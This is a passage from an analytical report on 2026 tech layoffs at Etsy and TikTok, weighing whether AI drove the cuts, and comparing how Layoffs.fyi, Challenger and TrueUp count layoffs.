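Very little of that saving would arrive in 2026. Etsy expected to finish the layoffs around the end of September, so it would save roughly $8 million to $14 million in the fourth quarter, far less than the severance bill. The timing fits Goyal's remark that the decision wasn't about "this quarter or even this year", but it would fit equally well if Etsy wanted lower costs in 2027.

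Etsy had some reason to cut jobs. It forecast that merchandise sales would grow 4 to 6 percent in the third quarter, down from 7.5 percent in the second. According to EcomCrew, chief financial officer Charles Baker had warned analysts in April that some of the factors lifting sales would fade during the year. Etsy also faced strong competition from Amazon, Walmart, Temu and TikTok Shop.

The strongest criticism of Goyal's account concerned how much money Etsy had. Steiner, who edits the trade site EcommerceBytes, pointed out that the layoffs came six days after eBay paid Etsy $1.4 billion for Depop. The Next Web's *Etsy is cutting 12% of its staff* also contrasted the layoffs with Etsy's plan to buy back its own shares. The committee that approved the layoffs authorised up to $2 billion of buybacks the same day, on top of the roughly $250 million Etsy had spent on buybacks in the second quarter.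 The $2 billion is about a quarter of Etsy's market value in late October.

The authorisation sets a maximum and has no expiry date, so Etsy may spend less. Having cash also doesn't oblige a company to keep jobs it doesn't need. But the money shows that Etsy made the cut by choice and was thinking about returns to shareholders at the time.

Steiner also noted that a partner at Elliott Management, an activist investor, sits on Etsy's board. Activist investors buy stakes in companies and press for changes they think will raise the share price. Elliott may well have favoured lower costs, but the coverage contains no evidence that it asked for the layoffs.

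Goyal responded to the charge of cost-cutting by saying that Etsy would keep investing and would hire in areas that mattered to its long-term strategy. Outsiders will be able to check this against Etsy's headcount. If the company mostly wanted different skills, headcount should rise back towards 1,800 as it recruits, and much of the saving will disappear. If headcount stays near 1,600 through 2027, a smaller workforce was probably part of the plan, even if nobody set a target at the start.

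### Was it about AI?

Goyal wrote in the memo that the decisions "weren't driven by AI", and an Etsy spokesperson repeated the denial to reporters. But Goyal also told staff that "AI is changing how all of us work", a remark that *Etsy slashes workforce by 12%, laying off 220* (Howland, 2026) reports alongside the denial. Goyal added that the skills Etsy needed would have to change as the tools changed.

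Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) used Etsy as an example of how chief executives were now careful to say that AI was reshaping work at their companies without saying that it was replacing workers.

Goyal's two statements are consistent if "driven by AI" means that software took over the work of the people who left. She wrote that Etsy wanted to combine talented people with new technology and "not replace one with the other".

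AI can also reduce the number of people a company needs by helping each of them do more, and Goyal's denial doesn't clearly cover this possibility. Etsy made most of its cuts in product and engineering, where AI coding tools would probably have their largest effect. That fits this explanation, but a company reorganising how it builds its website would cut in the same place.

A third way is for a company to let some people go because it wants others who know more about AI. Goyal described something close to this on the earnings call, where she said the changes were about "deepening our machine learning expertise" as well as building better teams. Etsy uses machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data, to decide which items to show each buyer.

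The two statements are compatible only because the denial is narrow. Goyal didn't say AI had no role in the reorganisation, and her comments on skills suggest that it influenced whom Etsy wanted to employ. She hasn't said how many of the 220 lost their jobs for that reason.

#### Why the denial is weak evidence

Etsy also had an unusually strong commercial reason to deny that AI was replacing people. It built its brand on handmade goods and the idea of "keeping commerce human". Wahba reported that AI-generated art and bot-created listings had damaged buyers' trust in the site. Sellers complained that these listings often appeared above their own in searches and undercut their prices, and many sellers had left.

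Sellers also distrusted Etsy's own use of AI. Value Added Resource's *Incoming Etsy CEO Says AI Will Help Sellers* describes an online event before Goyal took over, where sellers in the live chat objected to AI-altered pictures and automated enforcement of the site's rules. When someone asked whether Etsy would make sellers disclose AI art or let buyers filter it out, Goyal compared AI to earlier technologies, such as using a loom instead of weaving by hand.

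Etsy would have badly hurt its business by telling these sellers that it had cut 220 jobs because of AI. The company would probably have denied it whether or not it was true, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

A formal answer to the state might be more useful. New York, where Etsy has its headquarters, asks employers that file a layoff notice whether automation contributed to the cut. Etsy may not have needed to file one, because a 12 percent cut spread across teams falls well short of the federal threshold. But it could have needed to if the share cut in Brooklyn was higher or if it closed a whole unit, and New York's own law covers some smaller layoffs.

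Etsy's timetable is another hint. The company planned to have the cuts substantially finished by 30 September, 56 days after the announcement and four days short of the 60-day federal notice period. But "substantially" means some people could stay on the payroll longer.

#### Search, personalisation and ChatGPT

Search and personalisation are the areas of Etsy's AI work most clearly connected to the reorganisation. CX Dive reported that Goyal wanted to reshape the workforce partly to invest more in them. According to PYMNTS's *Etsy Uses AI to Fix Its Discovery Problem*, Etsy has built profiles of more than 65 million shoppers and uses them to choose search results, items on the app's home page and marketing messages. A company expanding this kind of system could sensibly lay off some engineers while hiring others.

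Shopping through ChatGPT has a much weaker connection to the layoffs. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that a partnership with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, let people buy Etsy goods within the chatbot. Since May 2026, Etsy has also been testing an app inside ChatGPT that finds and compares items from a plain-language description.

These services give Etsy another place to reach buyers, but they don't do the work of its product managers or engineers, and somebody has to build and maintain them. PYMNTS also reported that Goyal saw the bigger opportunity in Etsy's own platform.

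### The layoff of December 2023

Etsy had cut almost the same number of jobs less than three years before, but its chief executive at the time, Josh Silverman, gave a very different reason. In a memo quoted by Fortune (2023), he told staff that merchandise sales had been essentially flat since 2021 and that this was "not a sustainable trajectory". Etsy (2023) expected sales to fall slightly in the final quarter of that year.

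| | December 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut | 225 | about 220 |
| Share of workforce | 11 percent | 12 percent |
| Implied workforce before the cut | about 2,050 | about 1,820 |
| Merchandise sales | forecast to fall 1–2 percent (whole group) | up 7.5 percent (Etsy marketplace) |
| Expected one-off cost | $25m–$30m | $35m |
| Cost per job | $111,000–$133,000 | about $159,000 |
| Main reason given | flat sales | simpler structure, faster decisions |

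Etsy rounded its percentages, so the workforce figures calculated from them are approximate. By these figures, Etsy had about 1,820 people after the 2023 layoff and the same number just before the 2026 one. If both percentages cover only the Etsy marketplace, without Depop or Reverb, its workforce was about the same size at both points, and the 2026 cut made it clearly smaller. That is hard to explain as a change of structure alone.

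Silverman's layoff was also meant to help Etsy grow by focusing the company on a short list of projects he called the "Vital Few". But active buyers fell from a peak of around 93 million in 2023 to 86.5 million at the end of 2025, and the marketplace's run of rising sales began only in the last quarter of 2025. The layoff may not have caused the decline, since Etsy had other problems, but cutting 11 percent of staff wasn't enough to reverse it quickly.

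Goyal was in a stronger position because sales were already growing. That also makes her reorganisation harder to judge, because Etsy might have kept growing without it.

### The third-quarter results

In Etsy's next results, published on 28 October, merchandise sales rose 9 percent to $2.65 billion, above the company's forecast of no more than $2.58 billion. Revenue grew about 11 percent to $692.5 million. James (2026), in *Etsy CEO addresses friction of AI vs. human creativity*, reported that the number of active buyers grew for the first time in two years. That must be a comparison with a year earlier, because the number had already risen between the first and second quarters.

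EBITDA was $210.4 million, according to StockStory's *Etsy (NYSE:ETSY) reports strong Q3 2026, stock soars* (2026). The 30.4 percent margin was slightly above the 28 to 30 percent Etsy had forecast in August.

Higher sales explain the improvement better than the layoffs do. Etsy's running costs (revenue minus EBITDA) rose from about $473 million in the second quarter to $482 million in the third, but revenue rose by $24 million, so profit grew. Costs would probably have been a little higher without the layoffs, depending on when people left the payroll.

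Operating profit rose to 16.1 percent of revenue from 13.3 percent a year earlier, and it might have risen further without the restructuring. If Etsy booked the full $35 million cost in the third quarter, as planned, that lowered the margin by about five percentage points.

The results are also too early to show whether the new teams work faster. Etsy was still reorganising during the quarter, and most of what buyers saw on the site probably came from work done under the old structure. In August, Etsy warned investors that the restructuring might disrupt its business, but the sales figures show no sign of that so far.

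A week before the results, Etsy responded to some of the sellers' complaints about AI. Most listings must now include at least one unedited photograph of the product against a real background, and sellers must disclose more about their use of AI. Etsy also thinks AI can help find and remove listings that break the rules. That could eventually mean fewer people are needed to check listings, but it doesn't explain the August layoffs, which mainly affected staff who design and build the site.

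## What did TikTok cut, and what did it say about it?

In August, TikTok cut 250 jobs in Nashville and 75 in Bellevue, in two separate US layoffs. Two different companies employed these workers, and both gave reasons too general to explain much. Neither blamed AI but, unlike Zillow and Etsy, neither is on record denying that it played a part. In Dublin, where about 300 more jobs were being cut, TikTok's internal correspondence listed automation as one way to cover the work.

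| | Nashville | Bellevue | Dublin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut | 250 | 75 | about 300 |
| Employer | TikTok USDS Joint Venture | TT Commerce & Global Services | TikTok, under ByteDance's control |
| Work affected | partly content moderation | mostly TikTok Shop and other e-commerce | mostly content moderation and safety |
| Planned departures | 5 October | 19 October | from late August |
| Reason given | streamlining, aligning teams | restructuring | efficiency, global priorities |

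### The Nashville closure

When IBTimes UK listed TikTok on 8 August among the companies cutting "hundreds", it almost certainly meant the Nashville closure. It had covered that closure a day earlier in *TikTok Lays Off 250 Employees* (2026), and TikTok didn't file its Bellevue notice until 18 August. Asher's memo, the public source for the figure of 250, describes a permanent closure, so the jobs were not moving to another building in the city.

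It is unclear how many of the 250 were moderators. GeekWire wrote that most worked on moderation teams, while Outlook Business, relaying The New York Times, wrote only that the office housed part of the moderation team. Terry Vo, a Nashville councilmember, said some of the jobs were related to moderation, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *TikTok to close Nashville office, lay off 250 employees* (2026). TikTok didn't answer when reporters asked which roles were at the office.

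Only two years earlier, in 2024, TikTok had leased 143,610 square feet in the Moore Building on Music Row, roughly tripling its space in Nashville, and spent several million dollars fitting it out. That is about 570 square feet for each of the 250 workers, far more than offices usually allow, so the company had presumably expected to employ many more people there. Having so much unused space would be a good reason to close the office, but TikTok hasn't said that was why.

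The joint venture said it wanted to streamline its operations and "better align our teams for long-term growth". A spokesperson added that the decision was specific to Nashville and would bring teams closer together, which suggests that the venture wanted its staff in fewer places. It's unclear from this why the venture laid off all 250 people, or whether it offered any of them a job elsewhere. TikTok didn't respond when asked whether AI was a factor, which isn't evidence either way.

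A class-action law firm announced on 6 August that it was investigating whether TikTok had given the legally required notice. Judging by the public dates, the company seems to have complied, giving one day more notice than required. Locking staff out of their devices doesn't change that, as long as TikTok kept paying them through the notice period.

### The Bellevue notice

The notice that became public on 18 August covered TikTok's office at Lincoln Square North in Bellevue. GeekWire found that the jobs included anti-fraud and governance managers, staff who work with sellers and video creators, campaign managers, data scientists and software engineers. The 75 jobs span so many roles that the cuts look more like a reduction across the shopping business than the closure of one team.

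TikTok called the layoffs "necessary" and attributed them to "restructuring", according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle tech job cuts continue as TikTok lays off 75 in Bellevue*. KIRO 7's *TikTok to lay off 75 Bellevue employees* (2026) added that the company has said it regularly reviews its operations as its e-commerce business evolves. Neither statement explains why TikTok needed to reorganise.

TikTok stated in the notice that the layoffs were not connected to relocating or contracting out its operations or the affected jobs. Zillow had said the opposite about some of its Washington jobs. If TikTok's statement is accurate, the company wasn't moving these 75 jobs to a cheaper office or an outside supplier, but it could still have been dropping the work, spreading it among the remaining staff or automating it.

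The 75 jobs cut were less than 5 percent of TikTok's local workforce, which KIRO 7, citing the Puget Sound Business Journal, put at about 1,628. As with Google's cut, the public may know about it only because of Washington's stricter law.

### Two cuts by two companies

The combined total of 325 jobs doesn't count anyone twice, because the Nashville and Bellevue notices list different employers, places, dates and types of work. TikTok USDS Joint Venture closed the Nashville office. TT Commerce & Global Services LLC filed the Bellevue notice, which was on TikTok letterhead and listed two ByteDance employees as contacts. GeekWire and FOX 13 Seattle also treated Nashville as an earlier event.

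The split between the employers dates from January 2026. A 2024 US law had required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to give up control of the app in America or face a ban. To comply, a new joint venture took over the US platform on 22 January. Its three managing investors, the investment firm Silver Lake, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, each hold 15 percent, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent. According to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the venture protects user data, secures the recommendation algorithm and decides how to moderate content, while "TikTok global's U.S. entities" run e-commerce, advertising and marketing.

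ByteDance wholly owns those other entities (Caixin Global, 2025). TikTok's *Terms of Service* identifies one of them as TT Commerce & Global Services, formally named BD TikTok USA LLC. ByteDance therefore kept most of the business that brings in money. Fortune (2026) suggested that the venture's limited role might explain why the deal valued it at about $14 billion, a low price for an app with so many American users.

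The Nashville staff worked for a majority American-owned company, and the Bellevue staff almost certainly worked for a ByteDance subsidiary. Local reports that describe ByteDance simply as TikTok's owner are therefore out of date about Nashville, although they are right about Bellevue.

TikTok's statements don't link either cut to the change of ownership. Rob Enderle, a technology analyst quoted by ChinaTechNews.com, made that link, saying that new owners usually adjust staffing and that he expected layoffs at other TikTok offices in the US for that reason. This is a reasonable generalisation about takeovers, but Enderle offered no evidence about this one. The Bellevue cut two weeks later doesn't support his prediction, because the new owners don't control the shopping business.

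### TikTok Shop was growing quickly

TikTok Shop opened in the United States in late 2023. Momentum Works, a research firm in Singapore, estimates that Americans bought $11.8 billion of goods through it in the first half of 2026, 103 percent more than a year earlier. Lin's *TikTok fought to stay in the US* reports, from the same research, that TikTok Shop had 1.35 million US stores, up from 475,000. Its share of US online retail spending rose from 1.2 percent in July 2025 to roughly 2 percent a year later, according to card-spending and other transaction data from Consumer Edge.

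All these figures are outside estimates, and they are hard to reconcile. EMARKETER's *TikTok Shop’s growth points to a bigger role* forecasts US sales of $23.41 billion for 2026, a rise of 48 percent. Subtracting Momentum Works' first-half figure would leave $11.6 billion for the second half, less than in the first even though the second includes Christmas. The two firms are probably measuring sales differently. Both firms' figures show fast growth, but Momentum Works' show sales doubling rather than rising by about half.

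Sales estimates also do not show whether TikTok Shop makes a profit. A marketplace can double its sales while losing money on discounts, delivery and fraud, and its owner may then want to cut costs. Momentum Works found that average prices fell in 21 of 27 product categories, which is a sign of strong competition among sellers but weak evidence about TikTok's own margins.

Americans were also changing how they shopped on TikTok. A year earlier, half of sales came through videos and 14 percent through live broadcasts. By the first half of 2026, ordinary shop pages accounted for just over half, videos for 40 percent and live broadcasts for 8 percent. Total sales doubled, so live sales still rose from about $0.8 billion to nearly $1 billion, and video sales rose much more. The falling shares therefore don't clearly explain why TikTok cut staff who work with creators.

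#### The cuts of 2025

TikTok Shop had clearer problems when it cut jobs the year before. In February 2025 a senior executive, Bob Kang, criticised the US e-commerce team in front of the whole company for falling short of expectations, according to Outlook Business' *TikTok Lays Off More U.S. Employees Ahead of Potential Divestment*. Poor performance reviews followed in March, and some staff left with severance pay.

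US tariffs on Chinese goods then made things worse, reaching 145 percent in April. By early May, daily US sales by foreign sellers were down nearly 25 percent from the month before, according to TikTok Shop employees cited by Business Insider and, in turn, Entrepreneur. On 21 May, staff worked from home while waiting for emails about job cuts. Mu Qing, who had taken over the US business a month earlier, told them in a memo that the company wanted a "more efficient operating model", as Bloomberg's *TikTok Shop US Employees Told to Work From Home as Layoffs Loom* (2025) reported.

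By July 2025, TikTok's US e-commerce unit had been through three rounds of layoffs in three months. That month's Washington filings covered 65 jobs in Bellevue, 38 at TikTok and 27 at ByteDance, according to GeekWire. TikTok had around 1,000 employees in Bellevue at the time. If that figure is comparable with the 1,628 reported for the Seattle area in August 2026, the company hired far more people over that year than it laid off. However, the later figure covers a wider area, which may account for some of the increase.

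TikTok used much the same language to explain its 2025 cuts, made when sales were disappointing, as it did for the 2026 cut, which came after a year of rapid growth. Its statements are therefore a poor guide to whether TikTok Shop is in trouble.

### Moderators and automation

AI is more directly connected to TikTok's moderation jobs than to its shopping jobs, because software already does much of the moderation. The joint venture described the process to California's attorney general in its *Terms of Service Report* (2026). Automated systems check every post before it appears. They remove posts they rate as very likely to break the rules and send doubtful cases to human moderators. The moderators also review posts that users report, videos gaining popularity and appeals against removal.

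Better software can shrink the first of those queues. During 2024, the number of videos that moderators removed for shocking or graphic content fell by 60 percent as automated systems took on more of them. Four months before it closed the Nashville office, the venture also wrote that it was starting to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in moderation. These models can interpret context that older filters miss. The report mentions neither Nashville nor any plan to employ fewer people, so it shows only that the technology to replace some moderators existed.

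By summer 2026, TikTok had been cutting moderators for almost two years. *TikTok layoffs favor AI content moderation* (Nusca, 2024) covered a round in October 2024. In February 2025, the company began worldwide layoffs of trust and safety staff, who write and enforce its content rules. Its chief executive had earlier pledged under oath to spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety, as Ascott (2025) noted in *TikTok Slashes Trust And Safety Team*.

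In August 2025, TikTok was expected to cut hundreds of jobs in Britain and Asia as it moved towards automated moderation, according to StartupTalky's *TikTok Layoffs 2025*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report based on internal sources. The company gave no exact number.

TikTok resumed the cuts in Singapore in July 2026, and media reports said they also affected Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). MARKETING-INTERACTIVE's *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs in latest global restructuring* reported that TikTok said it was centralising its safety staff in a few main hubs and would keep investing in safety through technology. Again, TikTok didn't disclose how many people were leaving. The joint venture gave a very similar reason for Nashville a month later. The venture makes its own decisions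 about US moderation, but TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, sits on its board, and the two companies may have been following the same plan.

#### Dublin in 2026

TikTok put 667 Dublin jobs at risk in July 2026 and proposed to create 321 new ones, for which the affected staff could apply. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) estimated the net loss at about 300, slightly below the difference of 346 between those figures. (This was a new round. TikTok had put around 300 jobs at risk in the same city in March 2025.)

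The Irish Times saw internal correspondence in which TikTok cited greater efficiency and its global priorities. The company planned to move some of the work to other countries, outsource some to suppliers and give some to "automated" or AI-enabled systems. Staff in the new Dublin roles would take on some of the remaining work. This is the best evidence of AI's involvement in any of TikTok's 2026 cuts, since it comes from the company's own planning, but the reported plan doesn't show how much work would go to software. If most of the work went to a cheaper office abroad, AI would be a minor factor in the cuts.

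One affected worker had noticed a marked increase in the use of AI but didn't believe it was the "primary driving factor" of the cuts. He said the workload for the affected jobs had fallen and that the company didn't expect it to recover. Automated moderation could have contributed to that fall, so his account doesn't settle whether AI was the main cause.

The union objected mainly to how TikTok handled the process. John Bohan of the Communications Workers' Union said the company had "stalled and blocked" its members during the consultation, and called the new roles "little more than box-ticking exercises". Staff complained that TikTok had tested some of them on policies unrelated to their jobs when deciding who could stay. TikTok didn't respond to The Irish Times before publication. In a statement to the Irish Independent, quoted by Outlook Business, TikTok stressed the "hundreds of new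 specialist safety roles" it would create and said it was improving safety through new technology.

By mid-August TikTok was offering some staff one month's pay for each year of service, plus one extra month, if they signed an agreement to leave at the end of August. The Dublin office opened in June 2020, so even its first employees would get only about seven months' pay. Staff who signed had to give up any claim against the company and the right to make requests or complaints about its handling of their personal data.

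### What TikTok doesn't have to publish

Zillow's figures made it possible to estimate the savings and payback time of its cuts. Nobody outside TikTok can do the same for Nashville or Bellevue, because neither employer has published the cost of its cut, the expected saving or the number of people it employs. Oracle is a listed company and owns 15 percent of the joint venture, but that stake is too small for Oracle to include the venture's full results in its own.

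TikTok's executives also don't face analysts every quarter, so the company could leave the question about AI unanswered. Hofmann and Goyal gave incomplete answers about their layoffs, but they had to answer publicly, and investors could compare what they said with the next results.

Even the size of the workforce is uncertain. Entrepreneur, citing Bloomberg, put it at 7,000 US employees in May 2025, before the business was split in two. By that figure, the Nashville and Bellevue cuts together come to just under 5 percent of staff, but the true share could be quite different after a year of layoffs and hiring. Without a current headcount, outsiders also won't be able to tell whether TikTok later refills the jobs, which is the simplest check on Zillow and Etsy.

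Missing numbers also make TikTok's past layoffs look smaller than they were. LayoffCheck's *TikTok Layoffs*, an online list of reported cuts, counts about 1,610 jobs lost in eight rounds between July 2022 and August 2025. That total includes no job losses from the August 2025 round in London, which reportedly affected hundreds of people, because the list gives no figure for it.

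## Did tech layoffs in 2026 really overtake the 2025 total?

Layoffs in 2026 had narrowly passed the 2025 total by early August, according to the count used in the headlines. The lead was 3,153 people on 6 August and 699 on 2 September. The evidence that tech companies were laying people off faster than in 2025 is much stronger.

IBTimes UK reported that Layoffs.fyi had counted 125,759 people laid off at 264 companies by 6 August 2026, compared with 122,606 at 278 companies in all of 2025. That is an average of 476 people per company in 2026 and 441 in 2025. IBTimes UK also wrote that fewer companies had made cuts than "over the same period last year", which is a mistake because the 278 companies are the total for all of 2025.

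Layoffs at Zillow and Etsy made up about 0.6 percent of the 2026 figure. Adding TikTok's Nashville closure and Google's 52 job cuts brings the share to 0.8 percent, or roughly 1,000 people. That is less than a third of 2026's lead over 2025, so the 2026 total would still be higher without these cuts.

The most recent total in the press coverage, from Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026), was 123,305 people at 289 companies on 2 September. That was 2,454 fewer people than in the earlier count but 25 more companies, so somebody must have removed or reduced at least one large entry. The coverage doesn't identify which. By then, the lead over the 2025 total was no larger than the roughly 720 jobs cut at Zillow and Etsy.

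The difference in pace is much larger than the difference in totals. Layoffs.fyi's figures average 503 people a day in 2026, up to 2 September, compared with 336 a day in 2025. The two rates would be equal only if the 2026 total were about 41,000 too high.

### A few companies account for most of the total

| Company | Jobs cut in 2026, by 2 September | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about 21,000 | 17 percent |
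| Amazon | 17,267 | 14 percent |
| Dell | 11,000 | 9 percent |
| Meta | 10,400 | 8 percent |
| Microsoft | about 4,800 | 4 percent |

These five companies made just over half the cuts. Free Press Journal also listed PayPal, Block and Cisco at around 4,000 or more each, which brings the top eight companies' share to at least 62 percent. The other 281 companies cut fewer than 170 people each on average, so the overall average isn't typical of either group.

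The annual total therefore depends heavily on how many jobs a few large employers cut and when they announce the cuts. Microsoft's July cut alone was bigger than 2026's lead over 2025 in August. The 16,000 layoffs Amazon announced in January brought its corporate cuts since October 2025 to about 30,000, according to Mullick. If Amazon had announced them all in October, Layoffs.fyi would have shown about 139,000 layoffs for 2025 and 107,000 for 2026 by September. The daily rate would still have been higher in 2026, but the total would not yet have passed 2025's.

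### How Layoffs.fyi counts

Roger Lee, a startup founder in San Francisco, has run Layoffs.fyi since March 2020. It covers tech companies worldwide and includes only layoffs that companies have announced, the media have reported or Lee has otherwise verified. Each entry links to a source. According to the site, its figures are "likely an undercount" because many layoffs go unreported.

#### What is a tech company?

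Lee told the magazine Slate in 2023 that he had no strict definition. He included companies that sell software and usually those that had raised venture capital, and said he might change his mind. The 2026 list includes the carmaker Lucid Motors and the food delivery company Zomato.

PayPal and Block could just as easily count as financial companies. Leaving out either one would lower the 2026 total by about 4,000 people, more than its August lead over 2025. But applying the same rule to 2025 would also remove similar companies from that year's total, so the lead might change by less than 4,000.

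#### Layoffs of unknown size

Some companies announce layoffs without a number, or with only a percentage. Keenable's *Layoffs.fyi now counts 115,430 tech workers cut across 152 companies*, an automated extract of the tracker's data, lists 46 entries with only a percentage and excludes them from its sums. If those layoffs averaged 69 people each, they would add as many people as the August lead. But 2025 presumably had such entries too, and the lead would change only if the number of uncounted people differed between the two years.

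The layoffs missing from the totals aren't always small. Hale (2026) reported in *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring* that Oracle made another round of cuts in September without disclosing how many people were leaving.

#### The Oracle figure

Oracle's 21,000, the largest figure on the list, may be the fall in its headcount over its financial year rather than a count of layoffs. TechSpot (2026), citing the company's annual filing, reports that Oracle had 162,000 employees at the end of May 2025 and 141,000 a year later.

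If Lee used that figure, Lee may have miscounted Oracle's 2026 layoffs. Seven of the twelve months were in 2025, so some of those people probably left before 2026 began. The fall in headcount also reflects hiring, resignations and dismissals for poor performance, so Oracle could have laid off more or fewer than 21,000 people. Mullick cites April estimates of up to 30,000.

#### Cuts outside the United States

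A worldwide count avoids the gaps in American layoff notices, but it relies on local reporting. In early September, Free Press Journal cited reports that Oracle was laying off around 3,000 people in India that month. Any figure that stops at the end of May would exclude those jobs, and adding them would roughly restore the August lead.

Because the total includes layoffs in every country, it is also a poor measure of the American job market on its own. IBTimes UK quoted a worldwide figure right before describing the August cuts as job losses "across the US technology sector".

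#### Revisions

The 2025 total has also changed. NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026) put it at 122,549 people laid off at 257 companies. TBS's *Global tech companies with the highest layoffs* (2026), a chart with data to mid-March, put it at 124,201 people at 271 companies, a figure that Infinity Compliance (2026) attributed to Layoffs.fyi. By August, the 2025 total was 122,606 people at 278 companies.

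Corrections are normal for a database like this, and better than leaving known mistakes in the total, but the revisions are about as large as 2026's lead over 2025. The 2026 total in September was 896 lower than the 2025 total as it stood in March.

The table shows how far some of these choices would move the September lead of 699, taking each one separately.

| Change | Lead of 2026 over 2025 |
|---|---|
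| Use the 2025 total quoted in March | −896 |
| Leave PayPal out of 2026 | about −3,300 |
| Add Oracle's reported September cuts in India | about +3,700 |
| Count Oracle at 30,000 | about +9,700 |
| Move Amazon's January layoffs to October 2025 | about −31,300 |

The 2025 and 2026 totals were only 699 people apart in September, and tech companies kept cutting jobs through the autumn, so the 2026 lead has probably grown since then. Another large downward revision could still reverse it.

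### What other counts show

Other organisations count tech layoffs differently, and they disagree on whether 2026 had overtaken 2025.

| Count | 2026 | 2025 | Was 2026 ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi | 123,305 by 2 September | 122,606 in the full year | Yes, narrowly |
| Challenger, technology | 178,450 by end of November | 153,536 by end of November | Yes, by 16 percent |
| TrueUp | 196,349 by 23 October | about 246,000 in the full year | Not of the full year, but probably at the same date |
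| Washington state filings, information sector | over 4,000 by mid-May | lower at the same point | Yes |
| Revelio Labs, US tech | about 6,000 a month | no separate figure | Unclear |

#### Challenger, Gray & Christmas

Technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts from January to November 2026, up from 153,536 in the same months of 2025, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). The figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and publishes a monthly count of cuts announced by US-based employers. They offer the fairest comparison because they cover the same period in each year.

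That almost certainly puts 2026 above all of 2025. Technology companies would have had to announce nearly 25,000 cuts in December 2025, twice as many as in November, for that year to finish higher.

The increase came early in the year. Technology companies announced more than 52,000 cuts from January to March, the most for a first quarter since 2023, according to Bloomberg's *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026). They announced another 38,242 in May, over a fifth of the eleven-month total. In November they announced 44 percent fewer cuts than in November 2025, which reduced 2026's lead over 2025 from 21 percent to 16 percent.

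Challenger's count covers only US-based employers but is higher than the worldwide one, partly because it includes planned cuts, some of which take years to carry out or never happen in full. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) advises caution because the count doesn't separate layoffs due soon from later ones. It also says the count is based on state layoff data, which may include cuts that no journalist reported. The two counts also define technology differently. Challenger has a separate category for financial technology, where cuts rose from about 4,200 to 15,034, so including it would widen 2026's lead.

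Tech layoffs rose even as announced job cuts across all industries fell. Challenger counted 692,510 announced cuts by the end of November, 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. Much of the drop came from government, where announced cuts fell by 92 percent.

#### TrueUp

The count from TrueUp, a job search platform, is the least consistent with the headline. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that TrueUp had recorded 196,349 people affected by tech layoffs by 23 October. *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (CFO Brew, 2026) puts TrueUp's total for all of 2025 at about 246,000. TrueUp's 2026 count was therefore still about 50,000 below its 2025 total eleven weeks after IBTimes UK declared that 2026 had overtaken 2025.

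TrueUp's figures are higher than Layoffs.fyi's in both years. They cover all types of jobs at tech companies and include announced cuts that may not have happened yet.

A same-date comparison is harder to find. IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) cites a report of about 184,000 layoffs by 21 October 2025, based on TrueUp, Layoffs.fyi, layoff notices and press reports. If TrueUp's own count was close to that at the time, 2026 was about 12,000 ahead in late October. About 62,000 layoffs would then have come in the last ten weeks of 2025, which is a lot, though that includes Amazon's first round of about 14,000.

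TrueUp's figures show the same slowdown as Challenger's. TrueUp had counted more than 135,700 people laid off by mid-May, or about 1,000 a day. From then until 23 October, the rate was under 400 a day. If that rate continued, TrueUp's total for 2026 would be around 222,000, below the 2025 total.

#### State filings and Revelio Labs

In Washington state, layoff notices covered more than 4,000 information-sector workers by mid-May, ahead of both 2025 and 2024 (Nickelsburg, 2026, *Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country*). This is only one state, and an unusual one, since Amazon and Microsoft are based there. The 2026 notices also include some smaller cuts that employers didn't have to report in early 2025, before the state had its own layoff law, but these probably explain little of the increase, which came mainly from large employers such as Amazon, Oracle and Meta.

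Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, estimates that US tech layoffs were running at about 6,000 a month, compared with 2,000 a month between 2015 and 2019. Its chief economist, Lisa Simon, told Nickelsburg that layoffs had been high since 2022. The estimate doesn't show which year was worse because it has no separate figures for 2025 and 2026. It is mainly useful as a check on scale. Challenger's technology figure averages more than 16,000 a month, so a number for "tech layoffs" is hard to interpret without its source.

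### Why 2025 was a low bar

Layoffs.fyi's total had fallen for two years in a row before 2026.

| Year | People laid off | Companies | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | under about 162,000, as counted in January 2023 | not given | not given |
| 2023 | over 262,000 | over 1,180 | about 220 |
| 2024 | 152,922 | 551 | 278 |
| 2025 | 122,606 | 278 | 441 |
| 2026, to 2 September | 123,305 | 289 | 427 |

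The 2022 figure is only a rough guide, because the tracker may have added more layoffs to that year later. On 20 January 2023, the tracker's count for the new year reached 54,101. *Tech layoffs in 2023 are already one-third of last year's number* (Morris, 2023) described this as more than a third of the 2022 total. The 2023 figure comes from the recruitment company Index.dev (2026), which doesn't name its source, but the number fits the tracker's series. The same page gives 245,953 layoffs for 2025, which is evidently TrueUp's count. Comparing the page's two numbers would suggest that layoffs barely fell between 2023 and 2025, but Layoffs.fyi's own figures show a drop of more than half.

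By early September, tech layoffs in 2026 had reached only 47 percent of the 2023 total. If they continued at the same average pace, the year would end with about 184,000, more than 2024 and probably more than 2022, but well below 2023. The actual total will probably be lower, because layoffs have slowed in the other counts.

Since 2023, the number of companies making layoffs has fallen much further than the number of people laid off. In 2023, more than 1,180 companies made cuts averaging about 220 people. In 2025 and 2026, about a quarter as many companies made cuts, and the average cut was roughly twice as large. Part of this could be a change in press coverage, since a startup's layoff of 15 people may have attracted more attention in 2023 than later.

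### Layoffs are not the same as jobs lost on balance

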